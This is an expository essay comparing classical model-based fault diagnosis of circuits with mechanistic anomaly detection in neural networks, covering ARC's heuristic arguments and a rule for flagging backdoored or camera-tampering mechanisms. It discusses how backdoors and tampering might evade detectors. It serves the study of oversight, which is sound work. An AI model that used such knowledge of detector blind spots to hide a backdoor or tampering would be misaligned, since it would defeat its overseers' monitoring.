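A device with *n* components has 2ⁿ possible sets of faults. Limiting the search to small sets can still leave many to test. To show that a five-fault diagnosis is the smallest for a device with 1,000 components, a program that tests sets one by one must rule out all of the roughly 41 billion sets of four components.

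Working from conflicts avoids most of these tests, but it requires finding the minimal conflicts and their minimal hitting sets. Stern and colleagues describe both problems as NP-hard. Nobody knows of a fast general method for any NP-hard problem, and finding one would also give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are easy to check.

The difficulty of the second problem depends on what the engineer wants. *Efficient Algorithms for Dualizing Large-Scale Hypergraphs* (2011) explains that one minimal hitting set is easy to find by starting with all the elements and dropping them one at a time, as long as every set remains hit. A hitting set with the fewest possible members is much harder to find. Listing all the minimal ones can be impractical because there are so many. Twenty conflicts of two components each, with no component in common, have 2²⁰ minimal hitting sets, or just over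 a million diagnoses. When *The minimal hitting set generation problem* (Gainer-Dewar and Vera-Licona, 2016) surveyed some twenty algorithms, the computational complexity of generating the full list was still unknown. The same problem arises in database mining and in the design of drug combinations, where at least one antibiotic must "hit" each strain of bacteria.

No general procedure can test consistency for devices described in full first-order logic, so Reiter put the word "algorithm" in quotation marks. Circuits do not have this problem, because testing consistency there amounts to solving equations that a program can always decide.

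De Kleer and Williams expected the computation to be manageable in ordinary cases, because designers limit how components interact, so most sets of assumptions lead to no new conclusions, and because one, two or three faults usually explain the symptoms. They reported that GDE's work tended to grow with the square or cube of the number of possible faults, but acknowledged that even the list of minimal candidates could grow exponentially in the worst case.

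### What later algorithms do about it

Benchmarks partly support this optimism. In *On the Practical Performance of Minimal Hitting Set Algorithms* (2016), Pill, Quaritsch and Wotawa planted faults in four standard test circuits with 202 to 880 gates. They collected the resulting conflicts and gave several algorithms 300 seconds and 2 gigabytes of memory to find every minimal hitting set with up to three members. With one planted fault per test, the only two programs to finish every case were GDE's simple list-updating method from 1987 and a recursive algorithm that treats the conflicts as a Boolean formula and repeatedly splits it. Of the approaches they tested on the circuits, by far the slowest was encoding the task for a general-purpose satisfiability solver, a program that searches for values that make a logical formula true.

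The number of gates was a poor guide to difficulty. In the 880-gate circuit, a single planted fault led to 120 conflicts on average and 548 at most. Three planted faults led to only about 15 on average and 154 at most, so the triple-fault tests were easier. These times exclude the time needed to find the conflicts, because Pill and colleagues supplied them in advance. The corrected version of Reiter's method was often slower in this comparison, but in a complete diagnosis it has the advantage of obtaining conflicts as needed.

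By Theorem 4.4, the minimal diagnoses are the minimal hitting sets of the conflicts. Stern and colleagues observed that the minimal conflicts are likewise the minimal hitting sets of the diagnoses. In the circuit of multipliers and adders, the minimal diagnoses are {A1}, {M1}, {A2, M2} and {M2, M3}. A set that hits all four must contain A1 and M1, together with either M2 or both A2 and M3. The minimal such sets are {A1, M1, M2} and {A1, M1, A2, M3}, the two conflicts from which the calculation began. Stern and colleagues timed the whole task, using a program that alternates between searching for conflicts and searching for diagnoses and uses the results of each search to narrow the other.

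The new program had 30 seconds to find one diagnosis with the fewest possible faults. The comparison was with conflict-directed A*, an established method that gathers conflicts only when a candidate fails. On the 202-gate circuit, the new program solved 30 percent of the cases and conflict-directed A* solved 9 percent. On a 546-gate circuit, the figures were 9 percent and zero. These success rates are low for circuits of modest size, but the tests were severe, since some observations could only be explained by more than 20 simultaneous faults. The older method also did well when a few faults were enough.

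Other algorithms make trade-offs to save time or memory. *How should I compute my candidates?* (Rodler, 2022) classifies them by three possible guarantees: every answer is a minimal diagnosis, the algorithm eventually finds all minimal diagnoses, and it returns the best ones first. Random local search can handle much larger systems but may miss the true diagnosis, which Rodler considers unacceptable for systems such as aircraft. Another approach translates the system description in advance into a form that can be queried quickly, but the translation may be exponentially large. A third approach, used in *An Efficient Diagnosis Algorithm for Inconsistent Constraint Sets* (2021), does not use conflicts.

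Reiter's level-by-level search uses a lot of memory because it has to store a whole level of the tree before it starts on the next. The method in *Sound, Complete, Linear-Space, Best-First Diagnosis Search* (2020) explores one branch at a time and returns to abandoned branches when they look promising again. It still produces the diagnoses in order of probability, but its memory use grows only linearly. Reiter also left open whether the tree built before a measurement can help find the diagnoses after it. *DynamicHS* (2020) addresses this question by adapting the tree for repeated measurements.

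Recent work keeps the two-step structure and extends it beyond hardware. *Model-Based Diagnosis with Multiple Observations* (2025) covers C programs as well as Boolean circuits, and looks for one set of faults that is consistent with several failed runs. One algorithm it describes proposes a smallest hitting set of the conflicts found so far and checks it against each run. If a check fails, the solver returns the clashing assumptions, which become a new conflict. *A Unified Framework for Runtime Verification and Model-Based Diagnosis in LOLA* (June 2026) combines diagnosis with the monitoring of running systems, and still describes finding minimal conflicts and then their minimal hitting sets as a common way to compute diagnoses.

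### What a conflict proves

A conflict is a theorem about the device. From the circuit's description and the reading F = 10, ordinary deduction yields

AB(A1) ∨ AB(M1) ∨ AB(M2),

which means that at least one of these three components is abnormal. Reiter notes that a theorem prover can derive a conflict directly in this form. The deduction uses no failure statistics and no threshold.

The theorem's conclusions can be wrong if its premises are false. If a stray drop of solder joined two wires that the description shows as separate, F could be wrong even though all five components worked. Reiter acknowledged that his theory could not handle such bridges, because it needs a fixed list of the parts that might fail.

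An anomaly score for a neural network gives much weaker information than a conflict, although the papers on conflicts do not make this comparison or discuss anomaly detection. A high score means that the network's processing of an input looks unlike its processing of the trusted set, by the detector's measure. The network may have reached its answer by a different mechanism, or the input may be harmless but unfamiliar. Any threshold risks both false alarms and misses. Two high scores also do not combine as two conflicts do. The conflicts from F and G each contain at least three components, but together they prove that if only one component has failed, it is A1 or M1.

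## Ranking diagnoses and choosing the next measurement

After the readings F = 10 and G = 12, the circuit of multipliers and adders has four minimal diagnoses: {A1}, {M1}, {A2, M2} and {M2, M3}. Further readings can narrow these down, but each reading takes a technician's time. Reiter proved several results about how a reading changes the set of diagnoses, but he had no method for choosing which reading to take and credited de Kleer and Williams with supplying one. Their program, GDE, gives each diagnosis a probability and picks the reading that should leave the least uncertainty about which diagnosis is correct.

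### The probability of a diagnosis

GDE starts with one number for each component *c*, the probability *p*(*c*) that it has failed. These numbers come from the manufacturer or from observation. GDE assumes that components fail independently, so the prior probability of a diagnosis *D*, before anyone has observed the device, is a product:

*p*(*D*) = ∏ *p*(*c*) over the components in *D* × ∏ (1 − *p*(*c*)) over the components not in *D*

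If each of the five components fails independently with probability 0.01, the prior probability that all five work is about 0.951. The prior probability of the diagnosis {A1}, in which only A1 has failed, is 0.01 × 0.99⁴, or about 0.0096. For {A2, M2}, it is 0.01² × 0.99³, or about 0.0001.

Bayes's rule updates these numbers after each reading. It multiplies the probability of each diagnosis by a likelihood, which is how probable the reading would be if that diagnosis were true, and then rescales the results so they add up to 1. The likelihood is 1 if the diagnosis predicts the value the technician read, and 0 if it predicts a different value. If the diagnosis predicts no value, the likelihood is 1/*m*, where *m* is the number of values the wire could carry.

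Computing likelihoods from the design saves much data collection. Medical diagnosis programs usually have no such design. De Kleer and Williams cite a calculation that such a program would need 2,420 conditional probabilities for just 10 hypotheses and 5 yes-or-no tests.

In practice, GDE simplifies the third case by assigning a likelihood of 1 to any diagnosis that the reading doesn't contradict, so the four minimal diagnoses keep their prior proportions. Each single fault is 99 times as probable as each double fault. If we ignore all other possibilities, {A1} and {M1} get 0.495 each and the two double faults get 0.005 each. GDE gives {A1} and {M1} 0.478 each because it also counts non-minimal candidates such as {A1, M3}.

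### Expected entropy

A good reading should leave one diagnosis much more probable than the rest. GDE measures the remaining uncertainty by its entropy,

H = −Σ *p* log *p*,

where the sum runs over the diagnoses. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit, and one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The four diagnoses have an entropy of 1.08 bits, nearly all of it from the even choice between A1 and M1.

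To evaluate a wire before reading it, suppose first that every diagnosis predicts some value for it. Let *P*ₖ be the total probability of the diagnoses that predict the value *v*ₖ. If the technician reads *v*ₖ, only those diagnoses survive, and the probability of each rises from *p* to *p*/*P*ₖ. The entropy would then be

−Σ (*p*/*P*ₖ) log (*p*/*P*ₖ).

This outcome has probability *P*ₖ, so it contributes *P*ₖ times that amount to the average, which simplifies to −Σ *p* log *p* + *P*ₖ log *P*ₖ. Adding up the contributions of all the outcomes gives the expected entropy after the reading:

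Hₑ = H + Σ *P*ₖ log *P*ₖ

The last term is the negative of the reading's entropy, so the expected drop in uncertainty about the diagnosis equals the current uncertainty about the reading. GDE can calculate this from the current probabilities, without working out new probabilities for each possible result.

If some diagnoses make no prediction, GDE spreads their total probability, *p*(U), evenly over the *m* possible values when it calculates each *P*ₖ, and adds *p*(U) log *m* to the expected entropy. For the three unread wires in the circuit, all four minimal diagnoses make predictions:

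| Wire | {A1} | {M1} | {A2, M2} | {M2, M3} | Probability of the less likely value | Expected information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X (output of M1) | 6 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 0.495 | 1.00 bit |
| Y (output of M2) | 6 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 0.01 | 0.08 bits |
| Z (output of M3) | 6 | 6 | 6 | 8 | 0.005 | 0.05 bits |

The long calculation gives the same answer for X. A reading of 4 leaves only {M1}, so the entropy is zero. A reading of 6 leaves {A1} with probability 0.98 and each double fault with probability 0.01, for an entropy of 0.16 bits. Since the chance of a 6 is 0.505, the expected entropy is 0.08 bits, 1.00 less than the original 1.08.

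### Four inverters in a row

A chain of four inverters shows how the best place to probe depends on what the technician already knows. De Kleer and Williams give each inverter a failure probability of 0.01 and set the input to 1, so the output should also be 1. GDE scores each possible reading as 1 minus its expected information, computed with natural logarithms. Lower scores are better, and a score of 1 means the reading is useless.

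| Wire | Only the input known | Output is wrong | Output is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the first inverter | 0.98 | 0.45 | 0.999 |
| After the second | 0.96 | 0.31 | 0.998 |
| After the third | 0.94 | 0.44 | 0.999 |
| Output | 0.93 | already read | already read |

When only the input is known, the output is the best place to measure first. A wrong value near the input would narrow the search more, but a wrong value is more likely at the output because a fault in any of the four inverters could cause it.

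Once the output turns out to be wrong, the best wire is the one in the middle. It divides four equally likely single faults into two and two, which gives about one bit. A wire next to either end divides them into one and three, which gives about 0.81 bits. If the first inverter's failure probability is 0.025 instead of 0.01, the best wire is the one just after it, with a cost of 0.33 against 0.36 for the middle. (The published table lists these two costs under a correct output, but the numbers fit only a wrong one.)

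Even when the output is right, two faults may have canceled each other, as in Poole's pair of inverters. GDE gives the middle wire a score of 0.998, which rates checking it as almost worthless. Skipping the check is reasonable when readings are expensive and two faults would have to coincide by chance, but less reasonable for the diamond in the vault, where a thief deliberately makes an abnormal process produce a normal picture.

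### A confident wrong answer

In their longest example, de Kleer and Williams plant two faults in the circuit of multipliers and adders. M2's output is 2 too low and A2's is 2 too high, so G still has the correct value, 12. GDE starts with the outputs. After F reads 10, A1, M1 and M2 are equally likely single faults, each with probability 0.323. After G reads 12, M2 can no longer be the only fault, and the probabilities of A1 and M1 rise to 0.478 each.

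GDE then chooses X, which is consistent with the table of expected information. X reads 6, so M1 can't be the only fault either, and the probability of {A1} rises to 0.942. De Kleer and Williams suggest stopping when a candidate's probability approaches some threshold, such as 0.9, and using a higher threshold if a mistake would be serious. A technician who stopped at 0.9 here would replace adder A1, even though it is working.

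The 0.942 is calculated correctly. If parts fail independently at the stated rate, most circuits with these readings have a faulty A1. The next reading, Y = 4, shows that M2 and at least one other part are broken. After Z reads 6, {A2, M2} has a probability of 0.970. Although the technician has now read every wire, A1, M1 and M3 each still have about a 1 percent chance of also being faulty.

### Readings that create new diagnoses

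A reading can add diagnoses to the list as well as remove them. In Reiter's example, a reading of 5 at the output of M2 replaces the four minimal diagnoses with four triple faults.

M2 must be broken, because it should have output 6. The first adder received 5 from M2 and output 10, so either M1 wrongly sent 5 or A1 is broken. The second adder also received 5 and output 12, so either M3 wrongly sent 7 or A2 is broken. Combining these choices gives the new diagnoses:

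{M1, M2, M3}, {M1, M2, A2}, {A1, M2, M3} and {A1, M2, A2}.

The simplified calculation above considered only the four original diagnoses, so it gave a reading of 5 a probability of zero. Bayes's rule can't update on an event with zero probability. GDE avoids this problem in principle by also counting larger sets of faults. At a failure rate of 0.01, the four triple faults together have a probability of about 0.0002 before the reading.

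Single-fault diagnoses can safely be ruled out one reading at a time. Reiter proved that if the device is faulty and every current diagnosis predicts whether a certain reading will occur, any new diagnosis the reading produces has at least two faults. The single-fault diagnoses that remain are exactly those that predicted the reading. In the circuit, X = 6 leaves {A1} as the only single-fault diagnosis and produces no new multiple-fault diagnoses.

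Reiter also proved that a reading that contradicts no diagnosis leaves the list unchanged, and concluded that it provides no new information. When diagnoses have probabilities, such a reading can still change their ranking, because under the 1/*m* rule a diagnosis that predicted the value becomes more probable relative to one that merely allowed it.

### Looking one reading ahead

GDE compares single readings rather than whole sequences, so it can miss a better sequence whose first reading removes less uncertainty. Rodler and Schmid (2018) note in *Evaluating Active Learning Heuristics for Sequential Diagnosis* that finding the optimal sequence is NP-hard, and they describe looking one step ahead as a very good compromise. In *Sequential Diagnosis by Abstraction*, Siddiqi and Huang (2014) cite earlier tests on standard benchmark circuits with one fault each, in which GDE's method needed nearly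 as few measurements as the optimal plan.

Entropy is only one possible criterion, even among one-step methods. Rodler and Schmid give an example with seven components and six diagnoses, in which a technician can test any component directly. The entropy rule selects component 7, because the two results have probabilities of 0.48 and 0.52. Another rule selects component 1, because one result would leave only the most probable of the six diagnoses. A third rule selects the component with the greatest disagreement between individual diagnoses and their consensus, which is component 3, even though one result has a probability of 0.95.

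A more serious practical problem is that GDE needs a list of diagnoses to calculate the entropy, and in a large circuit the list can be too long to compute. Using only the most probable diagnoses makes the calculation feasible but usually increases the number of measurements. Siddiqi and Huang avoid the list by computing the probability of each wire's value directly from a probabilistic model of the circuit. Measuring the most uncertain wire worked poorly, because huge numbers of unlikely diagnoses distorted the estimates. They did better by first finding the component most likely to be broken and then measuring the most uncertain of its wires. Combined with treating groups of gates as single components, this method handled multiple faults in all but one of the benchmark circuits.

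GDE also treats all readings as equally expensive. *Troubleshooting Under Uncertainty* (1994) instead assigns each component a cost of observation and a cost of repair, and chooses actions by their expected total cost. It can therefore be better to replace a cheap part without first checking whether it is broken. *Trading Off the Costs of Inference vs. Probing in Diagnosis* (de Kleer and Raiman, 1995) describes an algorithm that weighs the cost of further reasoning against that of another probe. The algorithm behaves exactly like GDE when probing is expensive, and reaches a diagnosis at much lower total cost when computation is expensive.

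### Broken parts and shared causes

De Kleer and Williams call the 1/*m* estimate "suspect." It treats the output of a broken part as random, although a real fault may produce the same wrong value every time. The estimate can also change the probabilities considerably. In their example, where *m* = 16, each single fault predicts G correctly but makes no prediction for F, and each double fault predicts neither. Applying the 1/16 strictly therefore reduces the probability of each double fault from 0.005 to about 0.0003, though X is still the best wire to read. De Kleer and Williams argue that the error is usually small because the diagnoses that make no prediction tend to be improbable. A better estimate would need information about how parts behave when they fail, which GDE was designed to do without.

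Assuming independence can cause larger errors. Suppose M2 and M3 share a power supply that has a 0.005 probability of failing and breaking both, while the other failure probabilities stay at 0.01. Among the four minimal diagnoses, the probability of {M2, M3} then rises from 0.005 to about 0.20, and the expected information from reading Y rises from 0.08 bits to 0.74. X is still the best measurement, at 0.97 bits, but a technician who relied on the original numbers would dismiss a double fault that is present about one time in five.

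GDE could in principle handle dependent faults, but de Kleer and Williams warn that this would require "voluminous data." Reiter's logic can express one kind of dependence without any data. For example, the rule AB(*c*₁) → AB(*c*₂) means that a fault in the first component causes a fault in the second, but it doesn't give the probability of either fault.

### Reading a network's activations

GDE tries to save readings because a technician has to take each one by hand. In a neural network, readings are almost free. The computer calculates every activation in order to produce the output, and a program can store them all without changing the result. A detector can therefore examine all of them at once, and has no need to choose the most informative one. (The papers on GDE do not discuss networks, so this comparison and the conclusions from it are analytical.)

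What is scarce is knowledge of what a reading means. When a technician reads Y = 4, every diagnosis that predicted 6 is refuted. If a unit in a network has an activation of 4, usually nobody has a hypothesis that predicted some other value. In GDE's terms, every hypothesis then belongs to U, the set that makes no prediction. With *p*(U) = 1, each of the *m* values has probability 1/*m*, and the expected entropy becomes

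H + Σ (1/*m*) log (1/*m*) + log *m* = H − log *m* + log *m* = H.

The reading would leave the uncertainty unchanged, and so would many more of the same kind. An anomaly detector avoids this problem by learning which activations are typical on the trusted set. It can then compare a reading with an expectation, but only an expectation of what is usual.

Interpretability researchers have had limited success so far in supplying the missing meanings. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a test in which a language model had to pick, from a group of similar internal features, the one that would steer another model's output in a given way. The language model did not do this well with only descriptions of when each feature was active. It did better when it was also given information about how the features connect to later parts of the network, but the best error score was still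 0.355, where 0 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is the score for random ranking.

The closest counterpart to choosing the next probe is circuit discovery, the search for the part of a network that produces a given behavior. Researchers replace the activation of one component, run the network again, and see whether the behavior changes. These interventions are useful only because they affect the network, whereas de Kleer and Williams assume that a measurement does not affect the device.

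They also require a lot of computation. *MechRL* (2026) describes a search over tens of thousands of connections, and *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) describes a common "greedy" approach that tests each connection in turn. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) reports that a method that estimates each connection's contribution from a single run is about 100 times faster than ACDC, a standard program that uses interventions. But a faster search doesn't explain what the components compute either. *MechRL* automates only the search and leaves that interpretation to people.

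The result of an intervention can also depend on the comparison the researcher chose. In one task, a language model has to complete a range of years with a later year. The circuit researchers find can change substantially depending on whether their contrasting example ends in "01" or "00." A voltage reading in the adder circuit does not depend on the technician's choice of example.

GDE's other input, the failure rates, has no obvious counterpart in a network. A manufacturer can estimate how often an adder fails because it has made many copies of the same adder. A mechanism inside a trained network may exist only in that network, and it doesn't wear out. Someone could count how often the mechanism is active on ordinary inputs, but an attacker who knows a backdoor's trigger can activate the backdoor at any time, so past frequency may be a poor predictor for the next input. Giving every mechanism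 the same small probability would still require a list of the mechanisms.

### Two uses of independence

Independence has a different role in the theory of heuristic arguments, which the Alignment Research Center has developed to make "explanation" precise. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) considers how to estimate the average of a product, E[XY], when nothing is known about how X and Y are related. The default estimate is E[X]E[Y], so if X averages 3 and Y averages 5, the estimate is 15. An argument that X and Y tend to be large together would be a reason to raise it.

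GDE assumes that components fail independently. If two components share a power supply, this assumption is false, and the probabilities GDE calculates from it may be badly wrong. The presumption of independence is a starting estimate, not a claim that X and Y are unrelated, and one revises it when an argument reveals a connection. In this respect it resembles Reiter's normality assumption ¬AB(*c*) more than GDE's product of failure probabilities, since both are defaults that further information can overturn. But a contradiction with the observations forces one to withdraw a normality assumption, and logic determines when that happens. For heuristic estimates, the paper leaves open whether any general procedure can accept sound arguments for revision without also accepting spurious ones.

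## How mechanistic anomaly detection flags an input

Mechanistic anomaly detection starts by turning the behavior of interest into a number. In his 2022 post for the Alignment Research Center, Christiano writes *f* for a function that runs the network on an input and then measures one property of the output, such as how strongly the network predicts that the diamond will appear on camera. On the trusted set *D*, the value of *f* varies around an average, E[*f*]. A new input *x*\* then arrives, and its value differs from the average by

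*f*(*x*\*) − E[*f*].

The problem is to work out how much of this difference is due to the reasons that explain the variation on *D* and how much is due to something new.

Under this definition, the new reason doesn't have to be a bad one. One of Christiano's practice problems involves a language model writing a story in which a character gets a factual question wrong. The model may be unable to answer the question correctly, or it may be able to but predict that the character doesn't know the answer. If every example in *D* is of the first kind, a detector should flag an example of the second kind, even though the story's text could be the same.

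### Unusual inputs and unusual processing

Mechanistic anomaly detection differs from ordinary outlier detection, which tests whether *x*\* itself looks unlike the inputs in *D*. Either method can flag an input that the other does not. If an attacker has trained a backdoor into the network with an everyday phrase as its trigger, a text containing the phrase looks normal, but the network processes it abnormally. A vault under purple lighting may look unlike anything in the trusted set, but the network may still predict a diamond for the usual reason, that the diamond stays where it is.

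One could instead look for outliers among the network's activations, as many of Johnston and colleagues' detectors do. The simplest version of this has two problems, according to the talk *Heuristic Arguments*. It treats all directions in activation space as equally important, although some affect the model's behavior much more than others. It may also miss anomalies that aren't a linear function of the activations. The talk proposes finding the features that causally explain why the model does so well on *D*, and looking for outliers only among those. A simple feature might be the product of three activations.

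A toy example shows why a detector may need to consider products of activations. Suppose three activations each take the value 1 or −1, and their product is always 1 on the trusted set. The four possible patterns are then (1, 1, 1), (1, −1, −1), (−1, 1, −1) and (−1, −1, 1), and suppose they occur equally often. A new input gives (1, 1, −1). Each value and each pair of values in it is common on the trusted set, but their product is −1, which never occurs there. Because the averages and correlations on the trusted set are all 0, a detector that uses only those statistics gives the new pattern the same score as the four familiar ones.

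Checking every product is impractical. A layer with 4,096 activations has more than 11 billion sets of three, and some of their products will look odd on almost any input. An explanation of the network's performance would identify the few products that matter.

### What a usual explanation is

A predicted image of a diamond is a very specific pattern that few calculations would produce. It has millions of pixels, the views from different cameras agree, and the object stays the same from frame to frame. The usual explanation should show how this network's weights, applied to inputs like those in *D*, produce this pattern so often.

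Christiano gives a smaller example in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to fixed rules. A "glider" is a small pattern of live cells that travels diagonally, one cell every four steps. One sensor detects live cells at position (25, 25) and another at (75, 75). In every trusted example, the second sensor detects a live cell 200 steps after the first because a single glider travels from one to the other. On a new input, two separate gliders might hit the two sensors 200 steps apart by coincidence. A network that predicts the sensor readings would predict the same readings in both cases, but the explanation "one glider passes both sensors" accounts for them only in the trusted examples.

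Running the network on a million inputs and counting the results would show how often the pattern occurs, but it would not provide an explanation of this kind because it would not show how the weights produce the pattern. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a 2026 overview by one of its researchers, says that the center has no clear definition of "mechanistic." The center's working rule is never to assume that unobserved behavior resembles observed behavior.

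A proof would satisfy that rule, but Christiano doesn't expect anyone to prove that a large network's weights make diamonds persist. He hopes for a heuristic argument, which uses deductive reasoning but fills the gaps with defaults such as the presumption of independence. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* gives an example from prime numbers. A random number up to *N* is prime with probability roughly 1/ln *N*. Treating "*x* is prime" and "*x* + 2 is prime" as independent gives an estimate of about *N*/(ln *N*)² such pairs. The same reasoning gives the same estimate for *x* and *x* + 1, which is badly wrong. The correction comes from a second argument, that one of any two consecutive numbers is even.

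A heuristic estimator would be a program that takes a quantity and a set of such arguments and returns a best guess. The paper lists six properties that a reasonable estimator should have, such as respecting proofs and ignoring irrelevant arguments. According to the paper, no known estimator had all six.

### A small calculation

Cumulant propagation is the center's most developed example. Cumulants are numbers that summarize how a set of quantities varies. First-order cumulants are averages, second-order cumulants are variances and covariances, and higher-order cumulants measure departures from a bell curve. The method starts with the cumulants of the inputs and carries them through the calculation one step at a time, treating any cumulant it doesn't track as zero.

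*Formalizing the presumption of independence* applies it to the expression

(*z*₁ + *z*₂)(1 + *z*₂),

where *z*₁ and *z*₂ are independent and each has average 0 and variance 1. Suppose first that we track only averages. The first factor averages 0 and the second averages 1, so the estimate for the product is 0 × 1 = 0.

Suppose we also track covariances. Both factors contain *z*₂, so their covariance is the variance of *z*₂, which is 1. The average of a product is the product of the averages plus the covariance, so the new estimate is 0 + 1 = 1. This is exact, because the product expands to *z*₁ + *z*₂ + *z*₁*z*₂ + *z*₂², and only the last term has a nonzero average.

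The correction also shows that the output averages 1 because *z*₂ enters both factors. We can go further than the paper and divide a single output among the terms. If *z*₁ = 1 and *z*₂ = 0, the output is 1, so *f*(*x*\*) − E[*f*] is zero. But *z*₂² contributes 0, which is 1 less than its average, and *z*₁ contributes 1 more than its average. Neither value is rare, so this input is not an anomaly, but it shows that an average output can hide two departures that cancel.

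One of the method's known defects is that it can give a negative estimate for the average of a square, which can't be negative. Suppose *X*, *Y* and *Z* each have average 0 and variance 1, *Y* has a covariance of 0.9 with each of the others, and the covariance of *X* and *Z* is untracked. Setting the untracked covariance to zero gives an estimate of −1.2 for the average of (*X* − 2*Y* + *Z*)². Setting it to 0.81, the product of the two known covariances, gives 0.42. The paper reports no comparably efficient repair for the higher cumulants.

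Causal scrubbing, Redwood Research's alternative, uses an experiment instead of estimates of this kind. A researcher states which parts of a network's calculation matter for a behavior, replaces the activations that supposedly don't matter with activations from other inputs, and checks whether the behavior persists. Christiano thought causal scrubbing would probably run into similar difficulties.

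### The formal work in 2026

Progress since 2022 has been uneven. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) proposes further requirements for an estimator, based on the idea that a good estimator's errors should be unpredictable. One is that its current estimate should equal its best guess of what it would estimate after seeing more arguments. The center's *Research update* on this work rejects a formalization of this idea based on accuracy, because it ran into trouble even with small and simple sets of arguments, and leaves the right formalization open.

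Cumulant propagation itself has done much better. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimate the average output of simple layered networks (MLPs) with random weights, without running any inputs through them. They prove that their best method needs less computation than sampling, by a factor equal to the network's width, when the activation functions are polynomial, the number of layers is fixed and the error is sufficiently small. In experiments on networks 256 units wide with four hidden layers, it beat sampling by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. With eight hidden layers, it did worse than sampling once it tracked fourth-order cumulants.

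The result for rare events is the most relevant to anomaly detection, since tampering should be rare on a trusted set. The method estimated probabilities of about 1 in 570,000 with a relative error below 30 percent, using about as much computation as 5,695 samples would take. An event that rare would usually not appear in 5,695 samples.

These networks are untrained, but anomaly detection requires explaining trained ones. Training gives the weights a structure that random weights lack, and Wu and colleagues expect that finding this structure will probably require access to the training history. Handling real-world inputs, which follow no known formula, is another open problem. The Alignment Research Center has opened a public contest to improve the algorithms, which also uses random networks.

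Anomaly detection is no longer central to the program, and the 2026 overview lists it as an optional ingredient that is "mostly on the back burner." The overview's writer, speaking only for himself, reports that nobody has turned the hope into a mathematically well-defined conjecture. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), written on his return as the center's executive director, Christiano still expects that explanations will help define training objectives in terms of what causes a behavior. He has spent little time on this recently because he thinks the bottleneck is finding explanations in the first place. He gives the center about a 10 percent chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' labor obsolete.

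### The decision rule

A full explanation of the network's predictions would probably contain many reasons, and some of them might be bad. For example, even if no example in *D* involves tampering, the network may assign tampering a small probability on inputs like those in *D*, so the best explanation of its predictions would include tampering. The owner wouldn't know which reasons were bad, but Christiano's rule works without that knowledge.

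In the simplest case there are *N* separate reasons, each input works through one of them, and reason *k* accounts for a share *p*ₖ of the effect on *D*. The rule has three steps:

1. Choose a number ε that is at least as large as the combined share of all the bad reasons. The owner must justify it by how carefully they prepared *D*.
2. Call a set of reasons "plausibly good" if it accounts for at least 1 − ε of the effect. The true set of good reasons must be one of these sets.
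3. For a new input, find the plausibly good set that explains the *least* of the effect. If that set fails to explain it, flag the input.

In this example, the diamond appears on camera for one of four reasons: nobody approaches the vault (0.60), the lock stops a thief (0.35), a guard stops a thief (0.049), or someone tampers with the cameras (0.001). The rule uses only the numbers, not the descriptions.

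| Reasons left out | Share still explained | Plausibly good at ε = 0.01? | Plausibly good at ε = 0.05? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | Yes | Yes |
| Tampering | 0.999 | Yes | Yes |
| Guard | 0.951 | No | Yes |
| Guard and tampering | 0.950 | No | Yes |
| Lock | 0.650 | No | No |

With ε = 0.01, only two sets are plausibly good, and both include the guard, so an input on which the guard stops a thief passes. An input that works through tampering is flagged, because one of the two sets lacks tampering and doesn't explain it.

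With ε = 0.05, the rule still flags tampering, but it also flags the guard. This is partly because one possible set includes tampering as normal and excludes the guard. The set is allowed, though it looks perverse, because the guard might be the bad reason given only the shares and the assumption that bad reasons add up to no more than 0.05.

In this simple case, the rule flags every reason whose share is ε or less. It separates tampering from the other three only if ε is at least 0.001 and below 0.049. With ε = 0.0005, leaving out tampering would remove more of the effect than the rule allows, so tampering would pass as normal.

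In practice, an input's effect may have several reasons. Suppose the lock accounts for 0.5 of the effect, the guard for 0.3 and tampering for 0.2. The worst plausibly good set explains 0.8 of the effect when ε is 0.01 but only 0.5 when ε is 0.05, so the owner also has to decide how much of the effect must be explained. Finding the worst set means choosing which reasons to leave out, within a total budget of ε, to lose as much of the effect as possible. This is a version of the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard but has good approximation methods.

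### False alarms from rare reasons

Christiano considers an extreme case in which ε is one in a billion and the effect has a billion equally important causes, such as a billion different ways for an object to stay in place. Each cause has a share of exactly ε, so every ordinary input depends on a cause that the owner could leave out, and the rule flags every such input.

He calls this sort of failure mild and manageable. The owner can make ε smaller, which requires a cleaner trusted set. When a planning program uses the network, the owner can also ask the program for a range of plans in which each reason, even a rare one, occurs about as often as it does in *D*.

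That optimism depends on how finely the explanation divides its reasons, which his post doesn't pursue. In the vault example, suppose the explanation splits "nobody approaches the vault" into 600 variants, one for each combination of weather and time of night, each with a share of 0.001. With ε = 0.01, the rule now flags every quiet night, or 60 percent of ordinary inputs, even though the vault and the network haven't changed. It flagged only tampering when the reasons were coarser. A usable version of the rule would need some principle for deciding what counts as one reason.

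A harmless mechanism that never operated on *D*, such as a new defense against thieves, poses a more serious problem. Christiano suggests using a second sensor to address it.

### Why the reasons must resemble terms in a sum

The rule also restricts the choice among reasons. Christiano wants this choice to resemble picking terms from a sum, rather than training a classifier that can label individual cases good or bad arbitrarily.

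Suppose such classifiers did count as sets of reasons, and *D* contains 10,000 inputs. For any new input, there is a classifier that accepts everything except that input. It accepts all 10,000 trusted inputs, so it is plausibly good for any ε. The rule depends on the worst case, so it would flag every new input.

Treating the explanation as a sum of terms prevents this, because leaving out a term makes it explain *D* less well. The reason "light reflects from a stable arrangement of atoms" applies to an ordinary new input and to most of the trusted ones. Dropping it to make the new input look suspicious would also leave most of *D* unexplained, so the remaining explanation would no longer be plausibly good. Tampering can be dropped as a reason because it explains so little of *D*.

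### When the mechanisms are hard to tell apart

A list of reasons is useful only if one can tell which reason operated on a given input. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* looks for cases where this might be impossible. Its best candidate is an old test for prime numbers.

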